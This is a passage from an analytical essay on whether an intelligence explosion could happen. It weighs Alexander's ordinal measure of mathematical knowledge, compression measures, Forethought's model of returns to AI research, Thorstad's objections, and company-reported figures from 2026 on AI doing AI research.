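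Prediction does seem to track useful abilities when we compare language models with one another. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares models that differ in training data, design and size. Those that compress text better also get higher average scores on ordinary benchmarks, and the relationship is roughly linear. Like the strong general factor among language models, this relationship may not hold for other kinds of systems.

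*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that ordinary compression is the wrong thing to measure, because compressing text well doesn't show that a system has found the simplest programs behind it, as the ideal predictor would. It favours methods that search directly for those programs, such as running many small programs and counting how often each output appears. It also claims that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without this kind of search. That doesn't follow from the argument about compression, because an intelligence explosion needs systems that can build better systems, and a system might do that without coming close to ideal prediction, as human engineers do.

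Newer measures in bits can cover more than text. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure how many bits an AI system needs to reconstruct a target when it can use tools and look up information. They test this on targets including chess moves, protein sequences, questions and stories, and find that adding such components reduces the number of bits. The result is relative to a fixed set of tasks, interface and amount of computing power. Someone has to choose all three, so the tasks still reflect what people want to know, even if the unit does not depend on humans.

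That may be an advantage. A person who wants to know whether a machine will cure diseases has little use for its average success across all computable environments, most of which nobody will ever encounter. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a very high score would be impressively powerful and flexible, whether or not we call it intelligent. This is probably true on a sensible reference machine, but no system has yet been shown to score that high. For existing systems, we have to check separately whether a higher score brings anything people value. The compression study did this by comparing compression with benchmark scores, so its evidence for the less human-centred measure came from tests people wrote for their own purposes.

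## Alexander's ordinal measure, on which a creator outranks its creation

Like universal intelligence, a measure proposed by the mathematician Samuel Allen Alexander largely leaves humans out, but Chalmers's argument fails on it. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander scores machines by the mathematical facts they know and proves that a machine outscores any other machine it understands well enough. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), he concludes that, under idealised assumptions and for one theoretical type of intelligence, an AGI cannot create a more intelligent AGI "without outside help". His scores are ordinals, numbers for positions in a sequence, including positions that come after infinitely many others.

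### Counting past infinity

Suppose we list the even whole numbers first (0, 2, 4, …) and then the odd ones (1, 3, 5, …). Only finitely many numbers come before each even number, but infinitely many come before 1, so no ordinary number gives the position of 1. Mathematicians call that position ω (omega), the first infinite ordinal. Then 3 is at ω + 1 and 5 is at ω + 2. If another endless list followed the odd numbers, it would start at ω·2. The first ordinal after all of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on is ω², and far larger ordinals follow.

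Ordinals can increase forever, but any decreasing sequence of them must end. Fractions can keep decreasing, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. But a descent from ω must go first to some finite number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps. We can make the descent as long as we like by choosing a bigger finite number.

To name infinite ordinals, Alexander uses programs that print other programs.

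| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | the program for 0 | 1 |
| A loop that keeps adding another Print command | the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| Print(the loop) | the program for ω | ω + 1 |

A program counts as a notation if everything it prints is a notation. A program that prints nothing therefore counts, and the other notations are built up from it. Each notation represents the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. An ordinal is computable if it has such a notation.

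No program can print every notation and nothing else. If one did, it would itself be a notation, so it would appear in its own list, and its ordinal would have to be larger than itself.

### A score for what a machine knows

Alexander imagines ordering a machine to list every fact it knows in a simple mathematical language, then cutting off its senses and leaving it to work forever. Some of those facts will have the form "this program is a notation". The machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all the ordinals whose notations it recognises. If it recognised notations for every natural number but none for ω, its intelligence would be ω.

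To recognise the looping program in the table as a notation, a machine has to understand why all its outputs will be notations. It can't check them one by one, because the loop never stops.

Alexander argues that naming larger ordinals requires pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise. Someone could write notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on indefinitely without reaching ω, which takes the idea of replacing the whole series with a loop. Reaching ω² takes a further idea, and he conjectures that each such jump requires strictly greater intelligence than the last. He compares the ordinals to a ladder that no machine can climb completely, so the scale has no highest score, whereas universal intelligence is capped at 1.

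People have little influence on the unit, the format or the ceiling of this measure. It also doesn't need a reference machine, because changing the programming language shouldn't affect the scores of machines that can translate between languages. But a person chose this kind of mathematical knowledge to stand for intelligence.

### Why the creator scores higher

Alexander calls an AGI truthful if everything it knows is true. He proves that if a truthful AGI X creates a truthful AGI Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, then X has higher intelligence than Y on his measure.

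1. If someone ordered Y to list every notation it knows, Y would produce a list. Since Y is a program, some program can print that list.
2. X knows Y's code, so it can write such a program. Call it P.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
4. A program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so X knows that P is one.
5. P stands for the smallest ordinal above all those Y can name, which is exactly Y's intelligence. X's intelligence is above every ordinal X can name, including this one, so it is higher than Y's.

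Suppose Y recognises notations for every ordinary number and nothing more, so its intelligence is ω. P then stands for ω, and X scores at least ω + 1. X only has to paste Y's code into a program that simulates a machine following the order. It never has to run Y, which might take far too long.

Y can't use the same argument to outrank itself. If it knew both its own code and that it was truthful, the five steps would prove that it is more intelligent than itself, which is absurd. A truthful machine therefore can't know both, as the logician William Reinhardt showed in 1985. For the same reason, an AGI that prints a copy of itself can't know that the copy is truthful, which answers the objection that an AGI could at least equal itself by printing a copy.

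In the 2019 version of the theorem, one machine "totally endorses" another if it knows that the other is truthful and knows the code that generates the other's knowledge. Alexander proves that the endorser always scores higher. The theorem doesn't mention creation, and it applies to creators only because he expects them to know these things about what they create. When they do, the measure violates the first condition for self-amplification, that a system can build something that scores higher than itself.

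### The Knight-Darwin Law

Darwin observed that plants which seem to fertilise only themselves occasionally cross with others, for example when a storm damages the part that normally shields their pollen. The Knight-Darwin Law, named after Andrew Knight and Darwin, holds that there can't be an endless line of organisms in which each is the only parent of the next.

Alexander derives a counterpart to Darwin's law for AGIs. If each truthful AGI in a line created the next one alone, and knew its creation's code and that it was truthful, the scores would fall at every step. Ordinals can't fall forever, so the line must end or some of its members must have more than one creator. The two laws are alike only in form, since Darwin's generalises from observations of living things and Alexander's follows from definitions.

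Two AGIs that keep secrets from each other may be able to create a third that outranks them both. Suppose each writes half of the third one's code and hides that half from the other, but trusts the other's work. Both can trust the result, but neither knows all of its code, so the theorem doesn't apply to either of them.

This loophole is limited. A machine with both creators' combined knowledge would know the new machine's whole code and its truthfulness, and so would outrank it. Alexander makes a similar point about a single AGI that had built both creators. If that AGI could infer the new machine's code and truthfulness from theirs, it would also outrank the new machine.

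He also speculates about what his law means for policy. People who want robust AGIs might create many different kinds, so that the AGIs can collaborate on creating new ones. People who fear losing control might create only one, which would limit how far it could reproduce.

The ban on endless lines can be stated without ordinals, so it is also meant for readers who reject the measure. Alexander writes that it seems to disprove an intelligence explosion or "at least severely limit" it. This is too strong, because an explosion needs only a few dozen generations and the ban allows finite lines of any length. Only the claim that each creation ranks below its creator conflicts with Chalmers's argument, and that claim depends on the measure. Elsewhere in the paper, Alexander concludes more cautiously that an explosion is "at least not a foregone conclusion".

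### What real creators know

Alexander argues that a machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code, and will try to make sure the new machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. Today's AI developers have the code of their models, including the billions of numbers set during training. They can't predict everything a model will output. The theorem doesn't require that, but it does require them to know that the model will never assert a mathematical falsehood, however long it runs. They don't know this, and current language models do sometimes assert mathematical falsehoods.

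Even an ideal reasoner has trouble being certain about a machine like itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs by the same rules it uses. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine can't conclude that the statement is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. This is because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if this is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

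A machine that builds only successors it can prove reliable may therefore have to build ones that reason from weaker assumptions than its own. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this the Löbian obstacle, and notes that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning instead of logic.

Alexander's result depends on creators knowing that their creations are truthful, not just consistent. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) studies chains of mathematical theories in which each proves something about the next. If each theory proves that the next is right about a broad class of statements, including statements that a program is a notation, the chain has to end. If each proves only that the next is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, the chain can go on forever.

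A creator that accepts some risk faces no such barrier. Suppose a machine can't work out whether a certain program is a notation, and it builds a successor that assumes it is. The successor can be truthful and outrank its creator if the assumption is right, but it believes something false if the assumption is wrong. The theorem therefore rules out only improvements that the creator can be certain are truthful.

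Reasoning with probabilities is a less reckless way to accept risk. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that, under certain conditions, an agent that weighs outcomes by probability has no reason to prefer modifying its later self. Their results concern trust and don't show that such an agent could build a more intelligent one.

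In practice, developers use tests instead of proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only when it can prove the change will help. They consider such proofs practically impossible, so they tested each new version on a set of programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix software faults, rose from 20% to 50%.

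That doesn't contradict the theorem, because a coding score is not an ordinal. But it is evidence that a system can improve at useful work without proving anything about its successors. The agent also had outside help. People wrote the tests and the procedure for choosing which versions to develop further, and Anthropic supplied its language model, which stayed the same throughout.

Real systems can also learn after their creators finish building them. Alexander replies that someone could tell the creator everything its creation has observed, and the theorem would apply again. But this shows only that the updated creator outranks the creation. If a mathematician teaches the new machine a better way of naming ordinals, the machine may outrank its creator until someone teaches the creator the same method.

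### Knowing everything that follows

Alexander also assumes that a machine's knowledge is closed under deduction, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows. The five steps of the proof need only a few short inferences, which a real machine could make, so the assumption is less of a problem for the proof than for the meaning of the score. Under this assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess already knows the best move in every position, because the best moves follow from the rules. Skill at finding consequences, which is much of what people mean by mathematical talent, therefore doesn't raise the score.

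A dull program could therefore earn a very high score. For example, a program could start from the usual axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all of mathematics, and list their consequences one by one, interesting or not. It could run for longer than the age of the universe before reaching a theorem anyone wanted. Yet if the axioms are true, it outranks a brilliant machine that reasons only from the basic axioms of arithmetic.

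The measure therefore reflects what people care about very poorly. It ranks Einstein above a mouse if someone first explains ordinals to him, but it gives both the mouse and a brick a score of zero. A machine that asserts even one falsehood gets no score, because the definition covers only truthful machines. Alexander admits that he can say little about badly behaved agents, such as one that asserts 1 = 0 because it is angry about losing its senses.

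Alexander doesn't claim to have found the one true measure of intelligence. He allows that an AGI could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. He also accepts the AI researcher Pei Wang's earlier point that an AGI is much more than a set of mathematical facts. He says a creation could score lower than its creator but be faster and more successful in practice.

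Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, similarly separates theoretical limits from practical ones. Lu classifies a system by the problems it could solve with unlimited time and a fixed source of information. A system can't leave its class by rewriting itself unless it gets new information, but Lu doesn't treat this as a limit on practical improvement. In one experiment, programs learned a rule by asking a teacher 12 questions. After the mix of problems changed, programs that could revise how they chose questions had settled about 50% of the answers, on average over the course of learning, compared with 9% for programs that couldn't. A simpler method did better still, so the gain didn't depend on self-revision, but all of it occurred within one class.

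### When two measures disagree about the same machines

Suppose three machines, each of which built the next, score 10, 20 and 40 on a programming test, but ω·3, ω·2 and ω on Alexander's measure. The programming scores double with each generation while the ordinal scores fall, yet both sets of scores could be correct. Converting the programming scores to a logarithmic scale would not remove the disagreement, because it would leave the machines in the same order on that test.

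Chalmers's second reply therefore needs more than a measure that leaves humans out. Alexander's measure involves humans in little besides the choice of what to measure, yet the argument does worse on it than on a programming test that people wrote. This does little to support Dennett, because the argument fails here for reasons unrelated to human bias. The human-written test is probably the better guide to whether machines will build better machines, since building an AI system involves a lot of programming and hardly ever requires naming a large ordinal.

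## Measuring the ability to improve AI

Recent arguments for an intelligence explosion are mostly about how fast AI systems could improve AI, rather than how intelligent the systems are. They rely on measures of research output or software efficiency, either of which could serve as Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity, *G*. This makes the argument easier to test, because AI companies already use their own systems for research and publish some of the results.

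### How efficiency feeds back into research

Software efficiency is how much AI developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power. They raise it by finding better designs, training methods and data. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson model what would happen if AI took over all of this work. They hold hardware constant, so any acceleration has to come from software.

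In the simplest version, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies. Two copies write twice as fast, but the easiest discoveries are gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

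The full model represents this with a returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many copies do that work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Each doubling is faster than the last only if *r* is above 1.

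The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes a month.

| Doubling | Time if *r* = 0.7 | Time if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |

Five doublings, which make efficiency 32 times as high, take about ten months if *r* is 0.7 and about two and a half months if *r* is 3. In the faster case, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within three months. Physical limits would prevent that, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

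A value below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion in Chalmers's sense, which requires only a rise far above the human level within decades, whether or not the rise accelerates. With *r* at 0.7, two more doublings would take efficiency past a hundred times its starting level after about 20 months. The same rise would take about ten years if the first doubling took six months, which is roughly the current pace by Forethought's estimate.

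In the simplest version, however, the gain comes entirely from running more copies of the same system. A hundred copies of a researcher may get more done, but none is more intelligent than the original. The full model therefore also includes improvements in ability. An improvement counts as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's research output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

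### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet observe research done entirely by AI, so the estimates come from human research. They compare how often efficiency has doubled with how often research effort has doubled. For computer vision, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Forethought collects Epoch's results for five fields and adds a rough figure for algorithms in general.

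| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

For computer vision, the field most relevant to current AI, the 5th to 95th percentile range for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4, so *r* could be above or below 1. The figure for algorithms in general comes from comparing efficiency growth of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and degrees, and Forethought warns readers not to rely on it.

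Forethought's best guess for *r* in current AI is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the estimates, which leave out both new abilities and the improvements developers make after the main training run. Each of these might double *r*. Adjusting for them is reasonable but largely a matter of judgement, and without the adjustments the case for a value well above 1 is weak.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years would. These figures are careful opinions rather than measurements, because they come from a simulation whose input ranges the researchers chose themselves.

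*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same quantity by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It assumes that both triple every year, so *r* equals 1. But the published estimates of efficiency growth that it lists range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, those estimates put *r* between about 0.4 and 2.1.

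### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that rapid growth in AI could last long enough to matter. He considers the prediction of an intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

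Estimates of *r* are open to this objection, since a past value above 1 doesn't show that *r* will stay above 1 while AI improves by several orders of magnitude. Forethought agrees that *r* must eventually fall. But it sees no reason why the limit of AI capability should be only slightly above the first systems that can automate research, since humans are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. This is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but we can't infer from it how much.

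Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. The difficulty comes from the remaining ideas, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. In one of his examples, the productivity of computer chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its progress only by spending far more on research.

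The growth model already accounts for diminishing returns, because *r* measures how quickly research gets harder. Thorstad's example shows why they are not enough to refute the argument. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over that period, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is about four doublings. The value of *r* for chips was therefore about 5, close to Forethought's figures of 5 to 7 for computing hardware. Better chips did not do chip research, so progress in chips didn't accelerate. AI systems might do AI research, so the dispute is over the size of *r*.

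Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already found code review to be a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of its code.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck could limit an intelligence explosion to a brief burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduces the compute for that step by a factor of a hundred, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency has not quite doubled, and further work on the same step can save at most another 0.5 units.

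Forethought discusses two possible bottlenecks, the time it takes to train each new model and the compute that experiments need. Developers could shorten training by using part of each efficiency gain for speed. A 30-fold gain, for example, would let them train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. Experiments may be harder to speed up. About 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, and economists' estimates of how far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute are inconclusive. If extra researchers can't make up for it, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers.

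Selling AI services could pay for more computers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include this economic feedback as well as feedback between fields of research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads fast enough, but whether it would is one of the main things a sceptic would dispute.

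Thorstad's point about physical constraints applies mostly to hardware. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Forethought's model holds hardware constant, so these limits don't affect it directly. They would matter once software approached the best performance that existing chips allow.

Finally, Thorstad questions what it means for intelligence to grow. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. He asks anyone who claims that intelligence will grow this much to define intelligence and explain why the growth would bring better design ability or great power.

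Measures of efficiency meet the first part of this challenge. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That figure has a clear meaning, and one can accept it without claiming that AI became 700 times as intelligent. But it doesn't measure what the gain allows an AI system to do, so the second part of Thorstad's challenge remains.

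### What companies reported in 2026

The best evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from the companies that build AI. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than Anthropic's researchers | 50% (models from 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
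| Lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day | 1 (2024, as the baseline) | about 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| What OpenAI's median researcher spends on AI per day | near $0 (February 2026) | about $600 (late August 2026) |

Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude led. The spending figure comes from an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog. Willison (2026) guesses that the chart's steep rise after July came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

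In September 2026, OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

These figures show that researchers use AI much more than they used to, but a company could use AI for most of its research and still progress at about the same pace. Lines of code are a particularly weak measure, since a longer program is not necessarily a better one. When Anthropic published its 26% figure, it also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

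Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and compute. In simplified form, they multiply three quantities:

*r* × (research effort gained per unit of ability) × (ability gained per unit of efficiency)

If the product is above 1, each gain in efficiency leads to a larger one. A 10% gain in efficiency is estimated to add about 0.6 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which is used here to measure ability. If *r* is 1, acceleration sustains itself when each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

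To test whether the acceleration can sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no benefit at the start of this period. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 10% gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of about 5.5%, then one of about 3%, and the effect would die away. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

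This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the reported 9% would be enough. But staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points comes to only about 4% a point, below both thresholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get.

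In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose". They list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This is stronger evidence than a staff survey because it measures the models directly. It is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement, since 1.9 is just short of a doubling. But Anthropic's resources changed during that year, so the estimate doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without further investment.

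Even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. Cunningham and colleagues point out that returns could diminish too quickly or that one step could hold up all the others. So when a company says that AI does all of its research, we still need to know whether each generation of systems takes less time to produce than the last.

### Whether efficiency leaves humans out

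An argument about efficiency avoids some of the worst problems of human-centred measurement because its unit is an amount of compute, which doesn't depend on human performance. It doesn't require us to decide how much more intelligent a human is than a mouse, or whether a language model is more intelligent than a person.

It is also less affected by changes of scale. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling covers the same distance, so exponential growth is a straight line. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth accelerates even on that scale. The scale for ability matters less too. If Epoch doubled its scores, each point would add about half as much research effort, but each gain in efficiency would add twice as many points. The product of these two effects would stay the same, and so would the condition for efficiency to accelerate.

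However, the definition of efficiency still depends on human tests. Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency by the compute needed to train a system to a given level of ability, so someone has to choose a test to determine when a system has reached that level. The choice makes a large difference. Forethought reports that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months in image recognition, every 8 months in language modelling, every 4 months in the board game Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. Some of these estimates are rough and cover short periods, but using one rather than another could easily change whether *r* is above or below 1.

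A fixed score also doesn't measure new abilities. If developers learn to train a system as good as GPT-2 for a thousandth of the original cost, that doesn't tell us how much closer they are to a system that can plan an experiment, which GPT-2 could not do. Forethought thinks that new abilities have done much more than lower costs to make AI useful, so measuring efficiency on old tests may leave out the most important progress. Efficiency may also improve at different rates for small and large models, so results from small models may not apply to the systems that would do AI research.

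One way to avoid the tests is to measure AI by its effect on AI research. Forethought does this when it counts an improvement in ability as equal to some number of extra copies of the system. Once AI research is fully automated, this measure would require no human test scores. Before then, as Forethought admits, the meaning of one unit of software is less clear. Someone also still has to decide what the research is for. If a company tells its systems to raise scores on programming tests, the system that raises those scores fastest will count as the best researcher, whether or not it improves anything else.

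Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that scores on capability tests may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. They propose tracking other measures, such as how a company divides its research spending between capital and labour. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies.

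But the direct measures that companies have published also refer to people. Anthropic's index records the share of work that Claude leads instead of a human. It will stop at 100% when people lead none of the work, even if the pace of research is still changing quickly. OpenAI defines its research intern by how long tasks take a skilled researcher. These measures are good for tracking how much human work AI has taken over, but they can't show how far AI has surpassed people.

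Dennett's objection therefore still has some force, but it is weaker here than against an IQ. A badly chosen test could give the wrong value of *r*, but people could discover the mistake by comparing the resulting forecast with how long successive generations of AI take to build. A machine's IQ can't be checked this way unless someone specifies what the score should predict.

### What else would improve

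An explosion in research ability might not improve medicine, teaching or other things people value. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad abilities, which matter to the wider economy. Because only narrow abilities feed back into research, they could accelerate without broad ones doing the same. Chalmers raised this concern when he asked whether an increase in *G* would bring an increase in valued capacities, *H*.

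The abilities most likely to improve with AI research are those whose results a computer can check quickly, including programming, games and much of mathematics. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a program overnight and keep the ones that make the program faster. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that breakthroughs in computational chemistry could lead to new materials while progress in messier fields stays slow. People care about several of these fields, so even a narrow acceleration could matter a great deal.

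AI research doesn't consist only of such tasks. Recent models generally beat people who spent 8 to 40 hours on the same optimisation problems, but they still solve few complex debugging problems. Choosing which questions to study may be harder still, because a researcher may not know for months whether the choice was a good one. If progress requires that kind of judgement, narrow systems might run out of useful improvements to make. Systems that acquired this judgement would probably also become more useful outside AI research.

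Language models' abilities are strongly correlated, which gives some reason to expect other abilities to rise too. But the correlations might disappear if AI systems took over development and worked only on what helped their research.

The economic evidence so far is discouraging but hard to interpret. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Firms can take years to adopt a new technology, so these answers are better evidence of how companies use AI than of what it can do.

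A narrow system could also discover something that improves AI in general. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a method for learning from very few examples while a system is in use. Such a method would help most in fields where data are scarce. Chalmers's weaker condition would be enough, since the research system would not need to be good at medicine if it could build a system that was.

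Building that system might still require information that no amount of AI research can supply. Some researchers think most past progress in AI software came from better data. A research system can generate new programming problems and check the answers itself. But finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years requires giving it to patients and following them for that long.
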